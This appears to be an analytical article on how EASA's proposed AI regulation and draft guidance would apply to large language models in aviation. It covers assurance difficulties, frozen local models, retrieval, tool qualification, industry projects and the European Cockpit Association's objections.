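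The classification matters because the rule proposed in November 2025 leaves hybrid AI for later. Classifying LLMs as machine learning would not bring them under the rule either. Suppliers typically train an LLM to predict the next word in a large collection of text, then on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which the proposed rule also leaves out.

EASA has not explained how hybrid AI overlaps with generative AI, which it listed separately in the announcement that Unmanned Airspace reported.

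The draft guidance of June 2026, Proposed Issue 03, may go further. According to mefby's account of the opening chapters, the draft explicitly covers generative LLMs and would admit off-the-shelf models, which an applicant buys or downloads instead of training, subject to strict criticality limits and careful performance evaluation. EASA's announcement did not mention generative AI among the additions, but this is weak evidence that the draft excludes it, because the draft completes the scope of Roadmap 2.0, which includes hybrid AI.

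That reading is plausible, but it comes from a personal blog, and EASA's announcements do not confirm it. It also does not specify the limits. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA still grouped LLMs with "emerging technologies".

mefby adds that the draft covers only AI built for specific jobs. An LLM can attempt almost any task that involves text, so an applicant would presumably have to seek approval for one function, such as finding the right procedure in a manual.

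### Why LLMs are hard to assure

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

The first stage of training makes a model more likely to produce text like its training data, whether or not that text is true. Later stages can reward correct answers but don't guarantee them. A model that has learned how maintenance manuals are worded can therefore give a wrong torque setting in the right units and format.

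*Pre-Flight* (2026) tests large language models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations, regulations and general aviation knowledge. The best model scored 82.7%, missing about 52 questions; the best score in early 2025 was about 75%. Aviation professionals scored around 95% in a small, informal quiz. These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better. Even a model that matched the professionals would miss about 15 questions, and users could not tell from its overall score which answers to distrust.

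A company that buys an LLM usually can't answer EASA's questions about its training data, because the supplier chose the text and rarely publishes it. Downloading the weights doesn't reveal the data. The company can train the model further on aviation documents that it has checked, but those documents are only the last and smallest part of what the model learned from.

The tests are also less reliable when a model's training data are unknown. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposed rule, EASA listed independence between data sets among its requirements. If a model was trained on the test questions, it may score well by recalling the answers. *Pre-Flight* is open source, so future models could be trained on its questions. An applicant would do better to write new questions and keep them private.

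The operational design domain (ODD) is another problem. EASA acknowledged in Roadmap 2.0 that an ODD is hard to capture when the input has many dimensions. A runway camera's image has millions of pixels, but engineers can describe the camera's operating conditions with a few physical quantities, such as distance and rainfall. Nobody has a comparable set of quantities for the questions a pilot might type. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible questions of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ questions would remain. Adding "not" to one of them can reverse the correct answer, so a successful test of one question may be little evidence that the model will answer a similar one correctly.

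*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that tests alone can't certify even networks much smaller than LLMs. For some of these smaller networks, mathematical proof can provide the missing assurance. Researchers used a solver called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The same method seems unlikely to work on an LLM with billions of parameters, and engineers would first need to define formally what counts as a correct answer.

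Finally, if a company uses an LLM over the internet, the supplier can replace the model without the company knowing, and the company's test results then apply to a model it no longer uses. EASA told Halldale that it expects developers to introduce updates through "controlled and documented change processes", but a company can't apply these to updates it doesn't know about.

### What a frozen local copy fixes

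If the company keeps its own copy of the model with fixed weights, supplier updates won't affect it. The company can also set the software to always pick the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The same question should then produce the same answer on fixed hardware and software. This makes tests repeatable and helps investigators reproduce an answer after an incident, but a wrong answer will also recur whenever someone asks the same question.

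The other problems remain. The training data are just as unknown, the possible questions just as varied and the false answers just as fluent.

A frozen model also goes out of date. *Building Trust in the Skies* notes that LLMs lack information about recent airworthiness directives, which are mandatory instructions for correcting unsafe conditions in aircraft. By December, a model whose training data ended in January would lack eleven months of directives.

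Retrieval can help with this. The software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the user's question, so the operator can update the documents without changing the model's weights. The software can also show the user where an answer came from. *Building Trust in the Skies* treats the lack of such attribution as a basic conflict with aviation's traceability requirements, because a safety engineer can't validate a recommendation without its source.

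But the answer now depends on the documents and the search software as well as the model, so the company has to put all of them under configuration control. The search might return the procedure for a different aircraft variant, and the LLM could then accurately summarise the wrong procedure.

### One LLM in three uses

In its September paper, EASA distinguished AI-based systems, which support operations or human decisions, from AI-based tools, which can find patterns in large data sets, prioritise safety information or help identify emerging risks. Waller's slides showed "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate workstream.

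EASA suggests that approved organisations decide by risk whether to qualify a tool, which means producing evidence that it can be trusted with a particular job. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, already applies much the same test to conventional tools. EASA presented the principle as a contribution to international discussion, and it is not yet a rule for AI.

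Suppose an airline uses a frozen LLM to summarise 400 safety reports a month, and staff check the summaries. Whether this use is exempt depends on how they check. If the LLM leaves out an important fact in 2% of summaries, eight a month are defective. Nobody can spot a missing mention of smoke by reading the summary alone, so staff have to compare it with the original report. If they compare only one report in ten, they will on average find fewer than one of the eight.

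Fully verifying the LLM's output therefore means reading every report, which uses up much of the time the LLM was supposed to save. The airline might do better to have the LLM sort the reports by urgency while staff still read them all, because an error would then delay a report instead of hiding part of it.

A manufacturer might use the same LLM to draft compliance evidence, writing statements that link each requirement to the test showing that the design meets it. There is demand for this. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) describes certification as heavily manual work in which engineers struggle to keep data traceable across vast sets of regulatory documents. It proposes an LLM-based framework with provisions for data and model transparency to meet EASA's demands.

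If the manufacturer submits the LLM's statements unchecked, it is relying on the LLM and should qualify it. With 1,000 statements and a 1% error rate, about ten requirements would be supported by false evidence. The level of qualification would depend on the harm a false statement could do, which is far smaller for a reading light than for a flight-control computer. Qualifying an LLM for the flight-control computer does not look feasible at present, for the reasons above.

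Checking the statements is more realistic. An ordinary program can confirm that every requirement has an entry and that each cited test exists and passed. An engineer can then read the requirement and the test, without relying on the LLM's description, and judge whether the test covers the requirement. The manufacturer might need to qualify the program, but that is a familiar task.

If pilots ask the same LLM in flight what to do about a hydraulic failure, it becomes an AI-based system because it supports an operational decision. The exemption for verified tools no longer applies, even if a pilot reads every answer. Even at Level 1, where the pilot makes every decision, the applicant would need evidence about the ODD, the model's training and performance, and how crews use it.

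This distinction makes sense because a safety analyst can put a doubtful summary aside until the next day, while a crew may have only a few minutes. Pilots with time to verify the advice independently would have less need for the assistant. EASA warned in the same paper that people may over-trust a system's output, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

### Current projects and EASA's own use

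Developers are already working on products for all three settings. EASA (2026) announced that industry would present recent LLM developments at its AI Days conference in September, and AVweb reported a session on LLM research there. The ten finalists in the conference's AI Olympics competition included FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Another finalist analyses safety reports, and a third, Xcert AI, helps engineers with certification and compliance.

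AVweb did not identify the technology in any of these products, so they are better evidence of demand for such assistants than of LLMs reaching the cockpit. Conference attendees voted on the medals, which have no bearing on approval. The Lufthansa Group's research on an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant is more clearly relevant. Murdock reports in *The promise of AI's power and application of Aviation's 10⁻⁹ safety risk* that the group presented this research at an earlier AI Days conference, which also held a panel on AI-based tools in approved organisations.

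EASA staff also use LLMs. An EASA data-protection record covers their use of GPT@EC, the European Commission's LLM service, for "corporate purposes", with retrieved documents added where needed. The record's summary does not specify the tasks. Roadmap 2.0 had listed examples of AI use in other organisations that might suit EASA's work, including legal checks on draft rules and the assessment of data that companies submit for certification. If staff used an LLM to assess certification data, EASA would also have to decide who verifies the output.

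### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use because people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also warned that AI may invent solutions at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) without telling the user. The ECA was commenting on AI in general, but both problems are especially clear in LLMs.

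EASA's answer in the same article relies on explainability and human oversight. It said the proposed rule addresses unintended behaviour, uncertain results and inputs from outside the intended domain. Human-centred design and explanations during operation should help operators understand the system's limits and intervene safely.

This falls short of what the ECA wants. EASA accepted in Roadmap 2.0 that it may not always be possible to open the black box far enough, and that other measures may be needed for the remaining risk. The ECA's standard, applied strictly, would also exclude the runway camera, since nobody can follow a decision through millions of weights. EASA's approach is more practical in that case, because the system can draw its estimate of the runway's outline over the camera image, and in good visibility the pilot can see whether the two match.

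An LLM's explanation of its own advice is weak evidence, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. If a pilot asks why it recommended a diversion, the answer may not describe how it reached that recommendation. A link to the relevant passage in the manual is more useful, because the pilot can check the advice even though the model remains opaque. But checking takes time, which a crew may not have during an engine fire. It is also difficult to detect inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) if nobody can define that domain for free text.

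EASA's answer therefore works reasonably well when an LLM finds and quotes approved text for someone with time to read it, but not yet when the LLM composes advice for a crew under pressure. The ECA's objection is persuasive in the second case.

The ECA also wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. This conflicts with EASA's Level 2, which allows AI to carry out actions under human oversight, so better explanations would not settle the dispute. Kairós has avoided the dispute so far by presenting FOR-DEC AI as an adviser that leaves every decision to the pilot.
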